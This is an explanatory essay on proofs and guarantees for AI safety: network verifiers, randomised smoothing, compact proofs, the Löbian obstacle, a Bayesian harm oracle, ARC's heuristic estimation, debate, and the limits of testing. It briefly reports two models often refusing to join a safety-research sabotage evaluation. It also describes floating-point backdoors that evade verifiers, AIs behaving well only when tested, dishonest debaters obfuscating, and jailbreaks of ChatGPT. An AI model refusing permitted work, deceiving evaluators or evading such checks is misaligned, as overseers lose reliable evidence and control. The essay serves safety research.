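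α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the main set of problems. It proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points and PyRAT third with 1,228.4. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois leads the α,β-CROWN team, which had won four years running by 2024, according to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). The tool combines branch and bound with the formula-based bounds described above and runs them on graphics processors (GPUs). Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on this design. The organisers planned to present the next results in Lisbon in July 2026, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026).

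The largest network in the 2025 problem set was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its size alone overstates the field's progress, because difficulty also depends on the type of network and the property being proved. Some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change. The set also included two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models, but these had only about 70,000 weights each. Their designers had simplified them to make verification possible, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Some problems also cover only a tiny range of inputs, such as one in which a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

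Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that a language model's weights are too complex to verify, and some defenders reply that it is enough to verify what the model produces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a way towards verifying language models by relating transformers to simpler kinds of machine that theorists already understand. The competition's language problems avoid having to verify a language model's weights. In one, a language model turns a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains several paraphrases of the sentence, but the proof doesn't show that a new user's paraphrase will fall inside the box.

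The verifiers are also part of the trusted base, and they are large programs with bugs. One set of problems contains only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof there has almost certainly made a mistake. On the main problem set, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though most of these failures came from a tool that relies on sampling and is not claimed to be sound. Unlike Isabelle, most network verifiers report only an answer, without a proof that a separate checker could test. Kaulen and colleagues describe making the tools produce proofs as a long-term goal.

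### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of size by using only the network's outputs. They build a new classifier, *g*, from any classifier *f*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs *f* on them and returns the most common answer. If *f* gives the same answer for nearly all the noisy copies, a small change to the original image cannot alter the most common answer.

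The theorem makes this exact. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the probability that *f* gives the most common answer, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. Then the answer of *g* stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The method works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how many copies can switch to another answer. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would switch the most, and *R* is the distance within which even that classifier keeps its majority.

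The theorem is certain, but nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *f* gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies. If *p_A* were below 0.993, the chance of that result would be less than 0.1%. Taking 0.993 for *p_A* and 0.007 for *p_B* gives a radius of about 1.23. The method that produced this radius has at most a 0.1% chance of failing. More samples can reduce that chance but never to zero.

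The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, the best version for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and guaranteed within that radius. For a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44% and 12%. A radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The guarantee applies only to *g*, so it doesn't cover the product if a company certifies *g* but ships *f* because it is faster.

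### Learned certificates

Local robustness is about a single decision, but the pump makes 288 a day, and each one changes the wearer's blood sugar before the next. To prove something about a long run of decisions, control engineers use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is lowest at the target state and falls with every step from any other state in a given region, so the system moves towards its target like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

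Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is hard when the controller is a neural network, so researchers train a second network to act as one. They then use a verifier to check that its value falls from every state in the region. The proof depends on this check, not on how they found the function. As with the limiter's invariant, a proof about one step is enough for runs of any length. Other learned certificates are even more like that invariant because they define a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside.

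VNN-COMP 2025 included both kinds, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. One problem concerned a quadcopter that moves in two dimensions, and the combined network had only 275 weights. The other kind covered nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. These proofs need a description of how the controlled system responds. For the quadcopter, the designers used a small network trained to imitate the equations of flight, so the proof is about that network and applies to a real quadcopter only as far as the imitation is accurate. The pump would need a similar description of the wearer's metabolism, which would be much harder to get right.

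### Compact proofs

The work so far came mostly from the verification community. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) came from the alignment side, with funding from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues asked whether such an explanation could shorten a proof. They also wanted to prove a lower bound on the model's overall accuracy across all inputs, whereas local robustness covers only the inputs close to a given one.

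Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each had a single layer with one attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that sets how much each item in the input counts. The models learned to give far more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight.

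The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one valid proof is simply to run the model on all of them. A shorter proof uses the structure of the model to show that if it is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others too. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations based on the explanation. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. These are some of the averages:

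| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one part | about 2²¹ | under 0.001% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The model's actual accuracy is the same in every row. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the explanation matched the model more closely.

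The main obstacle is the part of the model that nobody can explain, which looks like small random noise. A proof has to assume that the errors from different parts combine in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly don't. When the team approximated each of four matrices in the attention mechanism separately, the proof had to allow for errors orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, which made the guarantee worthless. The bound of 0.8 in the small example was loose for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors fail to add up, which would make compact proofs about large models difficult.

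Later researchers extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to settle a disagreement between rival explanations of the same kind of network by showing that a new explanation gave shorter proofs of better bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) looked for proofs that require computation only in proportion to the number of weights. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. AI systems that write proofs may remove that obstacle, but the compounding errors would remain.

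### When the computer's arithmetic breaks the proof

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. As a result, a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which may vary with the processor and the software. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

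Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break verified robustness. They changed the brightness of an image until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they took the nearby image closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the network's answer. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the arithmetic and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. In the part of the test where they tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, it did not wrongly certify any of these images, because it could not prove robustness around them. But Jia and Rinard also designed a network that CROWN wrongly certified as robust.

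Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. An added neuron computes a sum like the one above and changes the network's answers depending on the result. The network was right on 98.11% of test images with 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers, including a version of the method behind α,β-CROWN, and none detected a backdoor of this kind. A different backdoor responded to the order of the additions. With the same software on the same GPU, that network was right on 98.11% of images when it processed ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed them singly. All the verifiers detected this backdoor. They all missed a harder version, but it was not triggered on any of the computers in the test.

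These attacks need an adversary who can choose the inputs or supply the network. Without one, rounding matters mainly when a property only just holds. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 still found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2017 Reluplex paper also stated that its floating-point arithmetic did not guarantee soundness.

The pump's manufacturer can deal with this more easily than most. It chooses the processor, so it can fix the order of every operation and have the verifier follow the same order and rounding. It could also run the network in whole-number arithmetic, as the limiter does. Szász and colleagues, and Jia and Rinard, both call restricted number formats a promising solution. An AI company that runs a model on several kinds of GPU, with changing batch sizes, would find it much harder to say exactly which function it has verified.

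### Robust and wrong

Even with perfect arithmetic, a proof of local robustness can be of little use, because the usual definition compares the network's answers near *x* with its own answer at *x*, which may be wrong. A network that labels every image "seven" is perfectly robust. Suppose the pump's network recommends two units of insulin when the wearer's glucose is 60 mg/dL, already too low, and nearly the same dose for every reading between 50 and 70. A verifier could prove that sensor error hardly affects the dose, even though the dose could put the wearer in hospital.

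One remedy is to compare the network's answers with the correct answers, as Cohen and colleagues did when they counted only images that *g* classified correctly. But this requires a correct label for each *x*, and nobody has labelled the inputs a product will receive in use. The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of the test images, and a new photograph will usually lie outside all of them.

The ACAS Xu properties avoid this problem because they specify what the network must do across a whole region of inputs. The pump's engineers could similarly require the proposed dose to be zero whenever the latest reading is below 70 and falling. They can do this because each input is a glucose reading with a known meaning. Engineers working with camera images would first need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which Seshia and colleagues found missing.

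## Theorems alignment researchers have sought about advanced AI

A network verifier needs a finished network and a property someone can write down. Some alignment researchers, however, have looked for theorems about AI systems that don't exist yet, including systems more capable than people. They cannot examine these systems, so they prove what would follow if one were built or trained in a certain way. Only experiments can show whether a real system fits that description.

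### "Provably friendly" AI

Critics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI ("friendly" was the institute's word for aligned). Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, replied in 2013 with *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. His main example came from cryptography, where designers sometimes market an encryption system as "provably secure".

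In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. Muehlhauser pointed out that this does not prove the system secure, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The formal requirements may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon noticed that Rabin's system became much easier to break if the attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. Other attacks exploit error messages or a computer's power consumption. The proof itself may also be wrong. In 2007 a team published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, and two years later another team broke it easily because a four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

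A verification researcher would attribute the first two problems to the trusted base and use a proof checker for the third. Muehlhauser expected the second problem to be much worse for AI, since specifying friendliness involves a lot of philosophy. He still wanted proofs, and gave MIRI's position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that without a proof it definitely would not. He supports the first claim well in the essay but gives no argument for the second.

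Yudkowsky had given a better reason for wanting proofs in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which the essay quotes. He was thinking of an AI that repeatedly rewrites its own code. He wrote that if a logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Other kinds of evidence get weaker as the number of steps grows. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand rewrites.

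MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI this way. One idea was to prove properties of only a top layer that controls the rest, much as the pump's manufacturer does with the limiter. MIRI also interviewed verification researchers for its blog, including Gerwin Klein of the seL4 team and Kathleen Fisher of HACMS.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that proves each rewrite safe has to rely on the reasoning of the AI it is about to become. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013, using a simplified agent (a program that chooses actions). The agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and its proofs use a formal system *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for reasoning. It now considers switching on a successor that is faster but follows the same rule with the same *T*. There is an obvious argument for doing so:

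1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent must prove this argument in *T* before acting on it, and it cannot prove the second line. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let Prov(*X*) mean "*T* proves *X*", and let the arrow mean "if ... then". The theorem applies to any *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

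If *T* proves Prov(*X*) → *X*, then *T* proves *X*.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano and colleagues, 2022) explains that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

Löb's theorem applies when *T* proves Prov(*X*) → *X*. Its proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and is equivalent, within *T*, to "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*".

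1. If *T* proves *L*, then it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*", since the two are equivalent. It can also check its own proof of *L*, so it proves that it proves *L*. From these two statements it proves *X*.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves Prov(*L*) → Prov(*X*).
3. Combining this with the supposition, *T* proves Prov(*L*) → *X*.
4. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
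5. *T* can check that proof, so it proves Prov(*L*), and by step 3 it proves *X*.

Let *X* be "this action is safe". If the agent could prove that the successor's proofs about the action are reliable, it could prove the action safe without the successor. It can therefore approve the successor only for actions it has already checked, so it has little reason to build one. If *X* is "0 = 1", *T* could endorse its own proofs only by proving 0 = 1.

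The obstacle does not affect verification researchers, because they don't ask Isabelle to prove its own logic sound. They include the logic in the trusted base and accept it for other reasons, such as its decades of use by mathematicians. The agent cannot do this because it acts only on proof.

An agent can partly avoid this problem if its system contains *T* plus an axiom that everything *T* proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses plain *T*. But that successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so the AI loses some of its power to reason every time it improves itself.

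*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) avoids part of the problem by allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean a ban on rewriting certain parts of its own code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle extends beyond Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like *L*. The paper offers two logics that remain consistent even when an agent can form such sentences.

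*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the human who builds an AI and the AI that builds a successor as facing the same problem, which it calls robust delegation. Nobody has a full solution, which would have to work however capable the successor is.

Even a full solution would guarantee little about today's AI systems, because they do not choose actions by searching for proofs. Experiments would have to show that a learned system takes only actions that its proof procedure has shown to be safe, and that "safe" in its formal language means what the designers intended.

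### A Bayesian oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the probability that an agent will cause harm, rather than a proof that it is safe. The bound was meant to hold even though nobody knows exactly how the world works.

Their oracle judges actions but does not take any. It keeps a collection of theories about the world, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Every theory *τ* starts with a weight, its prior. Once the oracle has seen some data *D*, it replaces the prior with a new weight, the posterior:

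P(*τ* | *D*) ∝ P(*τ*) × P(*D* | *τ*)

A theory gains weight if it assigned a high probability to what then happened. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the oracle scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose such an oracle is judging a dose that the pump's network has proposed, and it has three theories about the wearer.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the dose causes harm |
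|---|---|---|
| The wearer responds normally to insulin | 0.90 | 1% |
| Exercise has made the wearer more sensitive | 0.08 | 20% |
| The glucose sensor reads too high | 0.02 | 60% |

The weighted average of the three predictions is 3.7%, which is far too low if the sensor is faulty. Bengio and colleagues instead take the worst prediction among theories that are still plausible. Taking the worst prediction among all theories would be safe, but with enough theories it would block every dose. They choose a number *α* between 0 and 1 and rank the theories by posterior, highest first. A theory is plausible if its posterior is at least *α* times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. With *α* = 0.05, the first two theories pass and the oracle's estimate is 20%. With *α* = 0.01, all three pass and the estimate is 60%. The oracle blocks the dose if the estimate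 is above some limit.

The guarantee allows the method to fail with a small probability *δ*. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the oracle's estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action and for as long as the oracle runs. If the three theories about the wearer started with equal priors of 1/3, then with *α* = 0.01 the guarantee holds with a probability of almost 97%.

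The proof relies on the world producing data according to the true theory, which makes the data unlikely to count heavily against that theory. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. Otherwise, its posterior stays above *α*. Since all the posteriors add up to 1, that is enough to keep the true theory in the plausible set, so the worst prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

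Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for data that consist of independent samples from a fixed source. The oracle uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough observations, this prediction is never too low, but the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such asymptotic guarantees as part of guaranteed safe AI. For the pump, the products are 0.009, 0.016 and 0.012, so the oracle would use the exercise theory and estimate 20%. If the sensor is faulty, that is still too low, and the wearer can't know whether the oracle has seen enough data. Glucose readings also aren't independent samples, because each dose affects the readings that follow.

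Both results assume that the true theory is in the collection, and this is their weakest point. No theory a computer can hold will describe a person's metabolism exactly, let alone the rest of the world. The first result also requires an *α* based on the true theory's prior, which can be tiny when there are many theories. If a million theories have equal priors and *δ* is 5%, *α* has to be below 0.00000005. The oracle must then take into account almost any theory that the data have not practically ruled out.

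Their experiment shows how much this caution can reduce an agent's reward. An agent played a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 theories, and any reward above a threshold made the game explode. With *α* close to 0, the oracle blocked nearly every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With *α* close to 1, it blocked very few actions and the agent often died. In between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. A guarantee with 95% probability would need an *α* below 0.00005, which falls in the range where the oracle blocked nearly every action.

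The limit on each action also has to be much stricter than it might seem, because risk accumulates over repeated actions. In the game, a 10% risk of dying on each turn gives a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns. A pump that accepted a 0.1% risk with each of its 288 daily doses could harm its wearer about one day in four.

Another difficulty is that the oracle learns about harm from records. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the same data, so no amount of it will favour the first over the second. Bengio and colleagues found that a small enough *α* probably keeps both in the plausible set until the records first fail. If tampering with the records is a harm under the first theory, the oracle could block the first attempt to do so.

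In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made the idea part of a larger design called Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain data, another uses them to answer questions with probabilities, and the system is meant to have no goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if Scientist AI estimates that the probability of harm is too high. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly over so many theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the theorems do not cover that network's errors. Experiments would have to show that the network's estimates remain cautious even when a capable agent is searching for harmful actions that the network rates as safe.

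### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, wants to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of catastrophe. ARC supported the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that proofs about large networks are not a workable long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons. Worst-case errors build up, as Gross and colleagues found, and it is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

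The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept the argument that the digits of π look random, so a tenth of them are probably zeros. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Someone making such an argument assumes there is no pattern and revises the estimate when somebody points one out. The basic rule is the presumption of independence, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes as treating two expressions as independent unless there is an argument that they are not.

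Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes a small example. Suppose a detector classifies an AI model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring such a small probability by testing would require running the model on about 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately requires about three million.

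Because ARC does not ask for proof, the estimate in this example could be far too low. If a single kind of unusual input makes all three conditions true at once, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The calculation would look just as convincing until somebody found the connection. A valid proof cannot fail this way, because it would first have to establish that the conditions are independent.

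ARC therefore needs a way to tell whether an explanation has missed something, and has proposed surprise accounting. This method measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a coin toss. An explanation's total is the number of bits needed to state it plus the surprise that remains once you know it. ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs, whose two halves are joined by a final OR gate. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

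| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| So do the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate gives TRUE for three out of four random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The last explanation accounts for every output, because one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, so one of the two is always TRUE. ARC knows that no better explanation exists, barring a fluke, because it built the circuit by making 21 random choices for one half and then copying that half in reverse. With a trained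 network, nobody knows how low the total could go, so a low total is encouraging but does not show that the search is complete.

### What ARC has achieved so far

ARC's current goal is to do at least as well as random testing, which estimates a network's average output by running it on *N* random inputs. The squared error of this estimate is about the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every kind of network there is a "mechanistic" method that is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network.

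"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes that behaviour on unseen inputs resembles behaviour on the inputs you have seen. If a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, a tester would estimate that its average output is about 1. A mechanistic method with no explanation for the ones, and no other reason to expect them, would assume that the remaining outputs average 0 and give an estimate close to 0. This difference could matter for an AI that behaves well whenever it might be under test, because a hundred good results from such an AI are weak evidence about the next one. Winer's plan is to record structure as it appears during training, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

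The best result so far is for untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with ReLU activations and random weights. The method estimates a network's expected output by tracking an approximate probability distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probabilities of some events a hundred times rarer than testing could detect, with an error below 30%. For sufficiently rare events, no method did much better than guessing a probability of zero, according to the accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than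 sampling* (2026), and a catastrophe could easily be that rare.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* reported that the largest trained model its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and that they had failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432.

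The newest result is negative. ARC had worked for about six months on a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic methods can always beat random testing by at least a small margin. With random testing, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so the sum of the errors over *N* = 1, 2, 3, ... grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps this sum finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. They checked the counterexample in Lean, and it makes the main conjecture very likely false.

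The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC did find methods that beat random testing on several problems. But if beating random testing had always been possible, as the conjecture claimed, ARC could have worked around the lack of a definition of "mechanistic" by asking AI systems to search for methods that do so, which is a purely formal task. The project took about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues called it a strategic mistake because they thought they should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of solving the problem for them.

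In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Experiments can test only the second bet, and so far the evidence from trained networks is limited to those with at most a few dozen parameters. ARC would also need a good description of the inputs a model will receive in use and a detector that recognises a catastrophe.

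### Debate between AI systems

Oversight is hard when an AI's work is too complex for a person to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. One debater defends an answer and the other attacks it. They narrow the disagreement until it concerns a point small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The defender states the result at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, there must be a mistake in one half or the other, and the attacker picks a half to dispute. After twenty such rounds, the judge has only a single step to check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take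 far too long to read. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short proof.

Real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. The defender falsely claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of *x*. The attacker knows that one of these claims is false, because there is a fast test for whether a number is prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so the attacker has to guess which range to challenge and will probably lose. Such obfuscated arguments also appeared in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

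A 2024 version of debate avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but this loses much of debate's benefit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the attacker's job. In their protocol, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the attacker, called the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the error. If it is wrong, it loses the same amount.

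Suppose the example has 100 ranges, one of which contains the smaller prime. The estimator can say that each claim has a 99% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so *x* is not prime. The prover can't find the false claim either. It will almost certainly choose a true one, where the estimator is wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing.

The main theorem shows that an estimator using moderately more computation than the prover can limit a dishonest prover's average reward, even when the prover obfuscates. It also shows that an honest prover can secure a positive reward against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most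 *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most *ρ* × *ε* of changing.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. A conclusion that needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true has a *ρ* of 1,000. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are the only ones a prover can find for a true answer, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety.

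The phrase "not too much more" can mislead, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The reward that an honest prover can count on also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of subclaims, it is 1/4,096, while a single round can give a reward of up to 1, so training would have to pick up a very small signal. These are worst-case bounds, and real debates may be much less demanding, but only experiments can show whether they are.

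An early version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors. Muehlhauser had warned of this kind of failure in 2013.

To apply the theorem to a trained AI, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that training reaches an equilibrium, in which the estimator gives nearly the best possible reply to the prover and the prover could not do much better with a different strategy. If the arguments are almost always stable and the prover almost always knows the answers to its subclaims, then in every such equilibrium the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. They suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward, but this works only if the estimator is good, because a dishonest prover could earn a high reward against a weak one.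 The theorem shows that a strong enough estimator exists, not that training will find it, so developers would have to test the estimator separately, for example by training provers to deceive it.

The judge must also be right about the small questions at the end of each debate, or the debaters will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Experiments in which language models play both the debaters and the judge have shown some gains in accuracy on standard question sets. These experiments don't show how people would judge a debate between systems more capable than they are.

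The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. If a debate-trained AI chose the pump's doses and was right 99.9% of the time, the wearer would still get a wrong dose about every three and a half days, and the theorem puts no limit on how wrong that dose could be. Once the AI is in use, the questions may change and there may be no debate, so a safety case based on debate needs further assumptions about training and deployment, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes. The paper adds that a debater can answer honestly and follow all the rules, yet still reveal information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

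## What testing can and cannot establish

Companies release language models without proving any of these theorems about them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the usual evidence before a release comes from independent testing and red-teaming. Hoare's rules can't be applied to a trained model because it has no program text, and nobody has a general specification of good behaviour. People ask the same model for recipes, contracts and medical advice, and what counts as a good answer depends on the request.

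A tester needs only one task and a way to mark the result. The tester can compare a sum with the correct answer or run a program, but a person or another AI model has to judge a conversation with someone in distress. Software engineers call whatever decides whether an output is right a test oracle, which is unrelated to the Bayesian oracle of Bengio and colleagues. Thousands of small tests are easier to write than one general specification, and anyone with access to the model can run them.

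### Capability, propensity and red-teaming

A capability test measures what a model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Success shows that the model has the skill, but failure shows less, because the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more time.

A propensity test measures whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls such tests "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as coding assistants in an AI lab and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, though two of the models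 often refused to take part. Results like this measure how often a model misbehaves in scenarios that the testers made up.

Red-teamers can prove that a model has a flaw by finding an input that makes it behave badly, but failing to find one may only mean that they missed it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

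A statistical guarantee requires test inputs that resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Red-teamers choose the worst inputs they can think of, so their success rate does not measure how often the system fails for ordinary users.

### The 3/*n* bound

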